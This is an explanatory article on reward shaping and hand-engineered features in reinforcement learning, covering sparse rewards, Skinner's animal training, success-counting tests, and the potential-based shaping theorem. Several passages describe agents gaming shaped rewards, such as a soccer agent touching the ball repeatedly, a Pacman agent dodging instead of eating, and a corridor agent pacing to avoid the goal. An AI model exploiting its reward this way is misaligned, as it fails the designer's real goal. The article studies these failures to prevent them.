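# Reward shaping and hand-engineered features in reinforcement learning: benefits, reward hacking and removal

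## What shaped rewards and engineered features are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a board game or a simulated robot body, and receives a number, called the reward, that scores what happened. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. A person has to write the reward but doesn't have to show the agent the right actions.

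The reward for achieving the real goal, such as winning a game or reaching a destination, is called the task reward. It often comes too rarely for an agent to learn from. Designers then help in one of three ways. They reward partial progress (reward shaping), supply measurements that a human-written rule computes from the raw data (hand-engineered features), or write part of the agent's behaviour themselves (scripted behaviour). This help can make training succeed where it would otherwise fail, but it can also produce an agent that collects the added reward and neglects the task.

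### A corridor of four cells

A row of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, is enough to define the basic terms. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right at each step; moving left from cell 0 has no effect. Entering cell 3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, called an episode. Every other move gives 0. The definitions here follow Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a book-length overview of the field that works through a very similar example.

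The state is the situation in which the agent must choose, here the number of its cell. An action is one of the available moves. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Always moving right is one policy, and tossing a coin at every step is another. In the corridor, a policy fits into a table with three rows. In larger tasks, a neural network usually replaces the table.

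The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight from cell 0 to cell 3 collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. The value function gives the return that the agent can expect from each state if it follows a particular policy, so the value of cell 0 under "always right" is 0.81. We can also calculate this value by working backwards from the goal, because the value of a cell is the reward for the next move plus γ times the value of the cell where that move ends. Cell 2 is worth 1, cell 1 is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and cell 0 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. No policy does better, so these are also the highest possible values in the corridor. The coin-tossing policy reaches cell 3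 eventually but wastes moves on the way, so discounting lowers its expected return.

| Starting cell | Fewest moves to cell 3 | Value under "always right" | Value under coin tossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The designer chooses γ. With γ = 1, a policy that wanders for an hour before reaching the goal earns the same return as one that goes straight there, and Murphy points out that the values then give no short-term guidance on which way to move. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so cells 0 and 1 have a value of 0. A γ close to 1 still gives faster routes a slightly higher return. In Murphy's illustration with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

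### Why a rare reward makes learning slow

Suppose that each episode lasts at most three moves and that the untrained agent moves left or right with equal probability. Eight sequences of moves are then equally likely, and only right-right-right reaches the goal. The other seven all return 0, even though right-right-left gets within one cell of the goal and left-left-left never leaves the start. A learning algorithm works by comparing returns, but until the first success every return is the same.

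A success rate of one in eight is manageable, but in a corridor that takes twenty moves to cross, with a limit of twenty moves, the chance falls to one in 1,048,576. A longer time limit makes success much more likely. With no limit, an agent that moves at random crosses a corridor of n moves in n(n + 1) steps on average, which is 12 steps for the three-move corridor and 420 for the twenty-move one. But in many tasks, mistakes set the agent back further. If every wrong move sends the agent back to the start, as a fall does to a climber, the average becomes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps, or about 2.1 million for twenty moves.

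A reward like this, which is zero for almost all states and actions, is called a sparse reward. A dense reward comes at many steps, or for partial success. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) attributes the slowness to the early stage of training, when most methods that learn by estimating values must try actions uniformly at random if they have no prior knowledge. They can favour good actions only after enough of this exploration. In the simplest of these methods, the first success raises the estimate for cell 2 alone. The estimate for cell 1 rises the next time the agent steps from 1 to 2, and the estimate for cell 0 rises only on a further pass, so the effect of the reward spreads back one cell at a time.

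### How human help enters the system

A shaping term changes the objective. The designer adds a further reward F to the task reward R, and the agent trains on the shaped reward R + F. Some writers use the term "shaping" more broadly. *ARMS* (2026), a paper on training several agents together, also counts replacing the original reward outright. In the corridor, F might be 0.1 for every move to the right. The failed sequence right-right-left then returns 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, while left-left-left still returns 0, so the algorithm can learn from the difference before it has ever reached the goal.

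A designer's knowledge can enter the reward in several ways. *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trains agents to follow written instructions and uses two shaping terms. One depends on whether the agent moved closer to the goal. The other applies when the agent is near a state from a human demonstration, and encourages the action that the demonstrator took there. A person can also supply rewards live. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a set-up in which a human watches each state and action and gives the agent a numerical reward.

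Hand-engineered features change the agent's input. If the corridor agent receives a camera image instead of a cell number, it must learn to recognise where it is from thousands of pixels while also learning where to go. A designer can write a rule that turns the image into one number, the remaining distance to cell 3, so that the agent only has to learn where to go. The reward and the best route stay the same.

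Engineered features can change which situations the agent can tell apart. Murphy uses the term perceptual aliasing for observations that look alike but come from different places, which may need different actions. A badly chosen feature can introduce this problem. For example, if the goal is in the middle of a longer corridor and the agent observes only its distance to the nearest end wall, a cell on the left and its mirror image on the right produce the same observation, although the best move is right from the first and left from the second. A policy that receives only this distance cannot learn to treat the two cells differently, however long it trains.

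Scripted behaviour changes the action, because human-written code makes some of the choices and the learned policy makes the rest. If a script always moves the corridor agent right from cell 0, the coin-tossing agent with three moves succeeds one time in four instead of one in eight, because only two moves are left to chance. The agent also repeats the script's mistakes. If the script moved it left from cell 0, it would stay there for good, whatever it might learn about cells 1 and 2.

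These routes differ in what remains after training. A trained policy ordinarily maps states to actions without using the reward, so a shaping term affects the finished agent only through the behavior it learned during training. A feature or script is still part of the running system, so deleting one immediately changes what the agent perceives or does.

### From Skinner's pigeons to added rewards

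The word "shaping" comes from animal training. B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who studied how rewards alter behaviour, wrote about training by small steps in the 1930s, but Peterson's *A day of great illumination* (2004) found that he first shaped an animal's behaviour by hand in 1943. That year, in a Minneapolis flour mill, Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to knock a small wooden ball down a miniature bowling alley with its beak. The result "amazed us", he recalled in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11* (2022). According to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping*, the term first appeared in print in 1951, in Skinner's magazine article *How to Teach Animals*, which likens the trainer to a sculptor working a lump of clay.

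Skinner's textbook *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; hosted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014) describes how to train a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall of its cage. A trainer who simply waits for a peck may wait "many hours or days or weeks", which is the same problem that sparse rewards cause in reinforcement learning. The trainer instead starts by giving food when the bird turns slightly towards the spot. Once the bird turns that way more often, the trainer gives food only when it moves towards the spot, then for positions closer and closer to the spot, then for a forward movement of the head, and finally only when the beak touches the spot. A hungry bird that is used to the food tray usually reaches this last step in two or three minutes.

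Skinner's trainer withdrew the earlier rewards as the animal advanced. By the last stage the trainer rewarded only the peck, which a machine-learning designer would call the task reward. The trainer had to time this withdrawal carefully. In his instructions for teaching a dog to touch a cupboard handle, Skinner warned that if the trainer withholds food for too long after the dog has learned to face the cupboard, the dog may stop facing it and the trainer may have to teach that step again.

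Early work in robotics applied the method fairly literally. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) implemented a model of the trainer's successive approximations on a mobile robot, which learned several tasks by modifying its built-in behaviours. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, drew on behavioural psychology for a task that required both balancing a bicycle and riding it to a particular place.

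The meaning of shaping then narrowed. Laud and DeJong (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, define it as an artificial increment, positive or negative, to the task's own rewards. They observe that earlier shaping functions were static, meaning the additional reward did not vary with the agent's experience. They proposed a dynamic kind and compared it with static shaping and with no shaping on a simulated two-legged walker. The reference entry *Reward Shaping* still credits animal training as the inspiration, but defines shaping only as supplemental rewards that make a problem easier to learn. This definition omits the trainer's practice of gradually raising the standard. A static shaping term stays the same throughout training unless someone changes it.

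### What the help can cost

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that fails the designer's purpose. Murphy describes a soccer-playing agent that receives a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Skinner had earlier noticed a similar effect in families. A busy mother who answers her child only when it shouts is training it to shout, even though she doesn't want it to.

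Idling means doing nothing, or prolonging an episode, because that yields more reward than attempting the task. A simulated walker that loses points for every fall may learn to stand still.

A plateau is a long stretch of training in which performance on the task does not improve. For example, a game-playing agent might win 40% of its games and still win 40% after another week of training.

These failures can occur without shaping, since a task reward can be badly written too, but every shaping term is one more reward that somebody has to get right. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) notes that the reward function identifies the task. A designer who alters the reward may therefore set a different task by accident, and learning may then slow down or never reach the best policy for the original one. *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*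 mentions an extreme case in a footnote. If the shaping term equals minus the task reward, the shaped reward is always zero and every policy is equally good. Potential-based shaping terms are a safe family. They reward changes in a score of how promising each state is, and they leave the best policy unchanged.

Changing a reward sometimes helps a lot for very little work. In *Direct shape optimization through deep reinforcement learning* (2019), an agent designs shapes and earns a reward that depends on their lift-to-drag ratio. When the experimenters doubled every positive reward, the agent reached its final performance level after about 1,500 trial shapes instead of about 3,000, and that level was slightly higher. This is weak evidence about tasks in which the agent almost never succeeds, because it comes from a single task whose original reward already varied with the quality of the shape.

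*ARMS* states that the main goal of reward shaping is to speed up learning, but that using it may change the learned policy. Features and scripts involve a similar trade-off. Human knowledge saves the agent many early attempts, but may then limit it to what the designer thought worth rewarding, measuring, or doing. Outcome-only training, which uses the task reward with no shaping term, removes the risk that an added reward will mislead the agent, but the agent has to find its first success unaided. In the corridor of twenty moves with a limit of twenty, that means about a million episodes before the agent has anything to learn from.

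## Deciding whether a task needs a shaped reward

In the twenty-move corridor, an untrained agent succeeds about once in a million episodes. In most tasks, designers can't calculate this chance, but they can estimate it by running the untrained policy without learning and counting successes. If it succeeds often, the algorithm already has something to learn from, and a shaping term may add more risk than benefit.

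### Counting successes before training

In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether this count predicts successful training. Their tasks give a reward of −1 at every step until the agent reaches the goal, so the agent can't tell from any single reward whether it is getting closer. They let a policy move randomly for 20,000 steps, counted how often it hit the goal, and then trained agents with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. In simulated tasks such as reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, agents learned better in set-ups with more initial hits. The researchers settled on ten hits in 20,000 steps as enough.

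That threshold depends on the algorithm's settings. It stores the latest 100,000 steps and learns from random batches of 256. At ten hits per 20,000 steps, the store holds about 50 hits, so roughly one batch in eight contains one (256 × 50 / 100,000 ≈ 0.13). An algorithm with a smaller store or smaller batches would probably need more hits.

Vasan and colleagues then applied the test to four real robots that worked from camera images. Counting hits took 13 to 33 minutes per robot, and the untrained policies averaged 11 to 19 hits. All four robots learned their tasks, with 1.1 to 4.4 hours of experience. But the researchers had chosen time limits that would put the tasks above the threshold, so these trials give little evidence about tasks well below it.

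One robot arm averaged 13.0 hits with a 6-second limit on each attempt and 7.8 with a 30-second limit, since a long attempt can leave the arm stuck in an unhelpful position. A designer who finds too few hits can therefore try a different time limit before changing the reward.

For comparison, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) reports that random play in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player collects keys and avoids traps, earns a reward about once in half a million steps. That is 250 times rarer than the robot threshold. A count of zero also doesn't rule out a low success rate. If the true rate is 0.3%, a run of 1,000 episodes still has a 5% chance of containing no successes.

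Passing the test matters for the final result as well as for speed. Vasan and colleagues also trained the simulated arm on a dense reward for closeness to the target. It learned faster, but the finished policies took more steps to reach the target than policies trained on the plain −1 reward, about three times as many in the easy version of the task and twice as many in the hard one. The dense reward may not be the only cause, because the −1 version also ended each episode on arrival and required the arm to arrive almost at rest. The gap was small on two real arms.

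### What an intermediate reward saves

One task that clearly fails the test requires the agent to make n two-way choices in a row, and one wrong choice ends the episode. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, so it needs 2ⁿ episodes on average for its first success, which is 1,024 episodes for n = 10 and 1,048,576 for n = 20.

Suppose the designer adds a reward after the tenth of twenty choices. The agent needs about 1,024 episodes to find this reward. If it then repeats the first ten choices reliably, it needs about 1,024 more to find the last ten. The total is about 2,048 episodes, which is 512 times fewer than without the added reward. If rewards divide the task into k equally long stretches, the total is k × 2^(n/k), so a reward after every fifth choice reduces it to 4 × 32 = 128 episodes.

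The saving depends on the agent keeping what it has learned. Most algorithms keep taking random actions, and if the agent gets each of the first ten choices right only 90% of the time, it completes the first half in 35% of its episodes. The second half then takes about 2,940 episodes instead of 1,024, which is still far fewer than a million.

Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, proved a related result for value iteration, a procedure that repeatedly recalculates the value of every state from its neighbours. Each sweep through the states carries information about a reward back one step, so the number of sweeps depends on the distance to the nearest reward. In their small maze, the goal is 8 steps from the start and rewarded checkpoints are at most 3 steps apart, so adding the checkpoints reduces the number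 of sweeps from 8 to 3. The saving is smaller than in the choice task because value iteration updates every state in each sweep and does not need to find the goal by chance.

The proof requires checkpoints that the agent can pass only once per episode. The agent still finds the shortest path if every route runs through the same checkpoints in the same order, but it may take a longer one if different routes have different checkpoints.

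### How a rough guess can shrink the search

A designer rarely knows exactly where the right path runs. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, worked out how much a rougher kind of knowledge can save. Their designer supplies a guess Ṽ(s) for V*(s), the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s. They assume that for some number β ≥ 1

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state s.

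In the simplest case, the true value V*(s) always lies between the guess Ṽ(s) and βṼ(s), so a β close to 1 means the guess is accurate.

Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, builds on UCBVI, which explores by optimism. UCBVI counts how often it has tried each action in each state and adds a bonus to the rarely tried ones, which encourages the agent to test them. With no other knowledge, it may have to visit every state. UCBVI-Shaped scales the bonuses by Ṽ, so the agent spends less effort on states where Ṽ is low, and caps the estimated value of each state at βṼ.

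The cap lets the agent abandon whole regions. Suppose the best route from a junction is worth 0.8, and a left turn leads to a cell with Ṽ = 0.2. With β = 1.5, the cap on that cell is 0.3, so after a few visits the agent stops turning left and no longer visits any cell it can reach only that way. With β = 5, the cap is 1.0, which doesn't rule anything out.

Their theorem limits the regret, meaning the total return that the agent loses during training compared with the best policy. For K episodes of T steps each, with A possible actions, the main term is roughly

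T × βṼmax × √(S_left × A × K)

Here Ṽmax is the largest guess and S_left is the number of states that the cap does not rule out. The bound for ordinary UCBVI has the total number of states in place of S_left and a second factor of T in place of βṼmax. Dividing the bound by K limits the average loss per episode, and solving for K gives a number of episodes that is enough to guarantee a chosen average loss. Halving S_left halves that number, and halving βṼmax cuts it to a quarter. In a 100-step maze whose only reward is a 1 at the exit, βṼmax is at most β, perhaps 1.5, while the corresponding factor in the ordinary bound is 100.

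A further term accounts for testing each bad turning often enough to reject it. It grows only logarithmically with K, but it becomes large if the cap is just below the value of the best route.

The main prediction held in simulated mazes. The gain was large in a corridor where the agent starts in the middle and can use the guess to rule out the wrong half, but much smaller in a single corridor where all exploration leads the same way. These tests are favourable because the experimenters made each guess by distorting the true V*. UCBVI-Shaped never adds Ṽ to the reward, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the usual practice of training on R + F.

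### The effective horizon

Another line of theory concerns how far ahead an agent must look. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea to Laud and DeJong, who described shaping as a way to shorten the reward horizon, the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, turned a similar intuition into a quantity they could calculate and compare with real training runs.

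They define it through a simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy), which settles one action at a time:

1. From the current state, list every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. Try each sequence m times, acting at random after it until the episode ends.
3. Average the returns for each sequence, and keep the first action of the best one.
4. Move on one step and repeat.

With A actions and T steps per episode, this takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps of experience, or T² × A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon H is the smallest value of k + log_A m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy. In the worst case, the required experience grows as A^T, so a task with H far below T is much easier than the hardest tasks of the same length.

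In the task with twenty choices and a single final reward, GORP can set k = 1 and compare the two options for the first choice. After the right option, random play succeeds once in 2¹⁹ attempts, so m must be in the hundreds of thousands and H is about 20. Adding a reward at the halfway point raises the chance of seeing some reward to one in 2⁹ and lowers H to about 10.

Suppose instead that the task reward is the number of correct choices, paid only when the episode ends. The right first choice always returns at least 1 and the wrong one always returns 0. One trial of each is enough, so H is 1, even though the reward comes as late as before. The need for shaping depends on whether random play does noticeably better after a good action than after a bad one. A game with a final score may therefore need no shaping, while a game that reports only a win or a loss may need it badly.

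Laidlaw and colleagues calculated H for 155 tasks from Atari games, other video-game levels and grid puzzles. They compared it with how much experience two common algorithms, PPO and DQN, needed to find the best policy. The rank correlation was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, where 1 would mean that H ordered the tasks perfectly by difficulty. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. Both algorithms solved this task within 1.5 million steps, compared with a worst case of about 10²⁵ steps.

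They also wrote 77 shaped versions of the 33 grid puzzles, using potential-based terms. The effective horizon did less well on these, with a correlation between the predicted and actual change in the experience needed of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. Another measure reached 0.70 for DQN. Measures that ignore the reward, and so predict no change, were off by a median factor of only 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, which means the typical shaped version made only a modest difference, in either direction.

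### When a shaping term costs more than it saves

A misleading shaping term can make the search longer than having no shaping term. Suppose the term rewards the wrong option at the first of the twenty choices, and the agent learns to pick it 95% of the time. The chance of a correct first choice falls from 1/2 to 1/20, so the average wait for a full success rises tenfold, to about 10.5 million episodes. The same mistake at three choices multiplies the wait by 1,000.

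Zhai and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a small Pacman game. The agent received a reward of 10 for eating all the food and −10 if the ghost caught it. They tried three sets of added rewards and measured how often the agent won.

| Added reward | Wins after 500 episodes | After 1,000 | After 1,500 | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 per food pellet | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
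| 10 per food pellet | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 per food pellet and 1 per step survived | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

Rewarding survival led the agent to concentrate on dodging the ghost and neglect the food, although Pacman must stay alive to win. Rewards for food helped a great deal early on, but the agent with no added reward had almost caught up by 1,500 episodes. A designer who stopped the comparison at 1,000 episodes would have concluded that the task couldn't be learned without shaping.

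Potential-based terms leave the best policy unchanged, but they can also slow learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can direct exploration away from the useful states and delay learning without limit. *RECREG* (2026) gives an example from a grid world with safety rules, where automatically generated potential-based shaping made one algorithm slightly unstable and left it with a worse policy. With another algorithm, the agent retreated to the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward. A different shaping scheme improved both algorithms on the same task, so the problem was the particular shaping term, not shaping in general.

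A shaping term learned from the agent's own attempts can also reinforce the agent's mistakes. In experiments with several agents finding paths through a grid, *ARMS* found that agents that explored too little produced poor data, and the reward learned from that data reinforced their tendency to move in cycles. More exploration reduced the problem.

The theory offers little help in spotting a bad shaping term beforehand. A designer can be sure that β is large enough only by knowing V*, which more or less means having solved the task. If the cap is too low at a state on the best route, UCBVI-Shaped may abandon that route. Gupta and colleagues suggest running several values of β and gradually favouring those that earn higher returns. In their mazes, this worked nearly as well as knowing β unless β was large. The effective horizon is also hard to calculate beforehand because it requires a complete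 table of the task's states and transitions, and the 2023 paper covers only tasks without randomness. Bahrpeyma notes more generally that the best-known theorems about shaping show when it is safe but don't establish that it helps.

A designer can still compare short training runs with and without the shaping term, scoring both on the task reward. The Pacman figures are a reason to let the unshaped run continue for longer than seems necessary.

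### Choosing among the remedies

Shaping is one of several ways to get an agent to its first success. The table shows four of them applied to the twenty-choice task, assuming the agent retains whatever it learns.

| Remedy | Average episodes to a first full success | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| More experience | 1,048,576 | Cheap episodes |
| Reward at the halfway point | 2,048 | A reliable sign of progress |
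| Demonstrations that bring each choice to 80% accuracy | 87 | Someone, or something, that can already do the task |
| Starting near the goal and moving back one choice at a time | 40 | A way to place the agent in chosen states |

More experience is the simplest remedy, because it adds nothing that could mislead the agent. A simulator that runs 1,000 episodes a second finishes a million in about 17 minutes, while a robot that needs ten seconds per episode would take four months. Even the simulator quickly becomes too slow as the number of choices grows, and a task with forty choices would take it 35 years.

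A better algorithm can sometimes replace extra experience. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) cites earlier work in which a simple success-or-failure reward, with a suitable algorithm, outperformed a poorly shaped dense reward. Hindsight relabelling, for instance, learns from a failed attempt by treating where the agent ended up as the goal.

Starting the agent in easier states shortens the task without changing its reward. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses this method to teach simulated robots fine manipulation from a success-or-failure reward, and describes shaping as difficult and time-consuming to engineer for each task. The method is easier to use in simulators, which can usually load any state, than on physical robots, where someone may have to set up each starting position by hand.

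Demonstrations help when a person can do the task but can't easily say what counts as progress. Imitation makes each correct action more likely, and these small improvements multiply over a long sequence of actions. Demonstrations can also supply starting states. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* begins each episode from a carefully selected point in one recorded game. Training from a single recording can be unreliable. *Go-Explore* (2019) used extensive exploration to find its own successful runs of the same game, then trained agents on them. Only 40% of attempts to learn the first level from one run succeeded, while all five attempts with ten runs did.

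Shaping makes most sense when the agent can run only a limited number of episodes, nobody can demonstrate the task, and the agent can't start near the goal. It also needs a measure of progress that the designer has good reason to trust. In a maze, the designer can trust the number of steps left along the open passages, but not the straight-line distance to the exit, which also rewards the agent for walking into a dead end next to it.

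## Writing a shaped reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Even a good measure of progress can change the best policy if it is added directly to the reward. If the corridor agent gets a bonus at every step for being near cell 3, its best policy may be to stay near the goal and never enter it. A designer can avoid this by rewarding changes in the measure, so that the agent gains reward when it moves closer and loses a matching amount when it moves back. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the exact form these gains and losses must take to leave the best policy unchanged.

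### The theorem

The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which scores how promising the state is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the shaping term

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

with the same discount factor γ as in the return. According to the theorem, any policy that is best under the shaped reward R + F is also best under the task reward R, and the reverse. The potential can be any function of the state, even a badly mistaken one, but it must be 0 wherever an episode ends.

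In the corridor, suppose that cells 0, 1 and 2 have potentials of 0, 1 and 2. Cell 3 ends the episode, so its potential is 0. With γ = 0.9, the walk to the goal earns these shaping terms:

| Move | Shaping term | After discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1.62 |
| Total | | 0 |

The agent now receives a reward for the first two moves long before it first reaches the goal. The shaping term on the last move cancels that extra reward, so the return for the whole walk is still 0.81.

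Entering the goal from cell 2 now gives 1 − 2 = −1, but turning back is still worse. The agent loses 1.1 immediately and, even if it then walks straight to the goal, its return from cell 2 is −1.19. The gap between the two choices is 0.19, the same as without shaping, where the returns are 1 and 0.81.

Walking in a loop doesn't help either. The move from 0 to 1 earns 0.9, and the move back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which discounting reduces to −0.9, so the loop adds nothing. The sum depends on where the loop starts. Going from cell 1 to cell 2 and back adds 0.8 − 0.99 = −0.19. The agent recovers this loss later, because the loop delays the final −2 by two steps, which discounts it more. For this reason, Bahrpeyma warns against the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward. Single moves within a loop can earn a high shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total shaping reward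 by looping.

### Why every policy gets the same total

The proof needs only addition. For an episode of three moves through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted shaping terms are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂))

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives in s₁, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂). Everything in the middle cancels, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For an episode of N moves, what remains is

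γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is 0 where the episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, γᴺ shrinks towards 0 and the result is the same, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials don't grow without limit. The agent can't change s₀, because that is where it started. Shaping therefore lowers the value of state s by Φ(s), whichever policy the agent follows:

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

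Subtracting the same number from every policy's score changes neither which policy comes first nor the gaps between scores. Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, concludes that shaping therefore preserves nearly optimal policies too. A policy that scores 0.05 below the best under the shaped reward also scores 0.05 below the best under the task reward.

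### What happens with any other form

Ng and colleagues also proved that for any shaping term without the potential-based form, there is some environment in which adding it makes a worse policy look best. The term may still be harmless in many other environments.

The bonus of 0.1 that the corridor agent received earlier for every move to the right isn't potential-based, because the agent loses nothing when it moves left. With γ = 0.9, walking to the goal returns 1.08 and pacing between cells 1 and 2 forever returns only 0.57, so the best policy is unchanged. With γ = 0.99, walking to the goal returns 1.28 and pacing returns about 5.1, so the agent learns to avoid the goal, much as Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles.

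A designer who knows more about the environment has more shaping terms to choose from. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a term that can't favour any action because its average value is the same for every action in every state. Checking this requires the probability of every possible transition. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising every change to the reward that preserves the best policies in a given task. Potential-based shaping has the practical advantage that the designer doesn't need to know how the environment works.

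### What to do where an episode ends

Setting Φ(3) = 3 in the goal cell seems to be the natural way to continue the sequence 0, 1, 2. The last shaping term then becomes 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, and the discounted total becomes 0.9 + 0.72 + 0.567 = 2.187. This total is the leftover term γ³Φ(s₃) = 0.729 × 3 from the proof, and it acts as a bonus for ending the episode in the goal cell. The bonus does no harm in the corridor, because the episode can't end anywhere else and the agent should go there anyway.

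With two exits, the same mistake can change the best policy. In Grześ's example, the first exit has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first exit whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the first earns 900 and the second earns 109.

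Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping term from the last move. He found that this doesn't solve the problem, because the leftover term then depends on the state just before the exit, and the states before different exits can have different potentials too. He instead keeps the term and sets the potential to 0 in the state where the episode stops. If γ = 1 and every episode ends in a goal state, giving all the goals the same potential also works, since every policy then collects the same bonus.

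The rule also covers episodes cut short by a time limit. Suppose the corridor agent has three moves and goes right, right and left, so time runs out in cell 1. With cell 1 at its usual potential of 1, the shaping rewards for this failed attempt total 0.729. If the designer treats the potential of cell 1 as 0 on that last move, they total 0. Cell 1 keeps its usual potential whenever the agent passes through it and the episode continues.

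The size of the leftover depends on the discount factor and episode length. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), which studies agents that navigate with a limited view, calculates that after 324 steps with γ = 0.99, the leftover is at most about 4% of the largest potential. With γ = 1, discounting wouldn't reduce it.

Several agents learning together need the same precaution. Grześ describes a two-step game whose outcomes are worth 10, 9 and −10 to the players. The players would not normally settle on the outcome worth −10, because one of them could do better by acting differently. If that outcome is given a large enough potential, neither player gains by acting differently.

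### The potential as a first guess

The theorem compares finished policies, so a designer can't use it to predict how the agent will learn. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explained what potential-based shaping does during training with the Q-learning algorithm.

Q-learning keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) is the return that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each move, the algorithm compares the old estimate with a new one:

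error = reward + γ × (highest estimate in the next state) − Q(s, a)

It then adds a fraction of this error, called the learning rate, to Q(s, a).

Wiewiora compared a learner that receives the shaping terms with one that trains on the task reward alone but starts with Φ(s) added to every estimate for state s. He proved that if the two go through the same experience, they make identical corrections at every step. In the first walk through the corridor, for example, the shaped learner begins with estimates of 0 everywhere, and the unshaped learner begins with 0, 1 and 2 in cells 0, 1 and 2.

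| Move | Error of the shaped learner | Error of the unshaped learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 + 0 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.8 + 0 − 0 = 0.8 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| 2 to 3 | (1 − 2) + 0 − 0 = −1 | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 |

The two learners' estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in state s. Most agents choose an action by comparing the estimates. For example, an ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one. Adding 2 to every estimate in cell 2 changes none of these comparisons, so the two learners also choose each action with the same probability.

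A potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, which training gradually replaces with estimates learned from experience. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update keeps 90% of the old estimate, so after 44 updates the starting value has a direct weight of less than 1%. This is why a bad potential can't do permanent damage in Q-learning, as long as the agent keeps trying every action.

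It can still make learning much slower for a while. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks where the agent has to find a goal, the time to the first success can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting estimates are too low. The growth is only polynomial if the estimates are high enough and actions have no random effects. With high estimates, an action that turns out worse than expected drops below the untried ones, so the agent tries those next. With low estimates, the first mediocre action looks better than everything untried, and the agent keeps repeating it.

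For a small task whose value estimates fit in a table, Wiewiora recommended setting the initial estimates and leaving the reward unchanged. He thought the shaping term might still be useful in tasks with continuous states, because a designer can write almost any function as a potential but can't easily give the matching initial estimates to a learner that can represent only some functions.

### When the hint works

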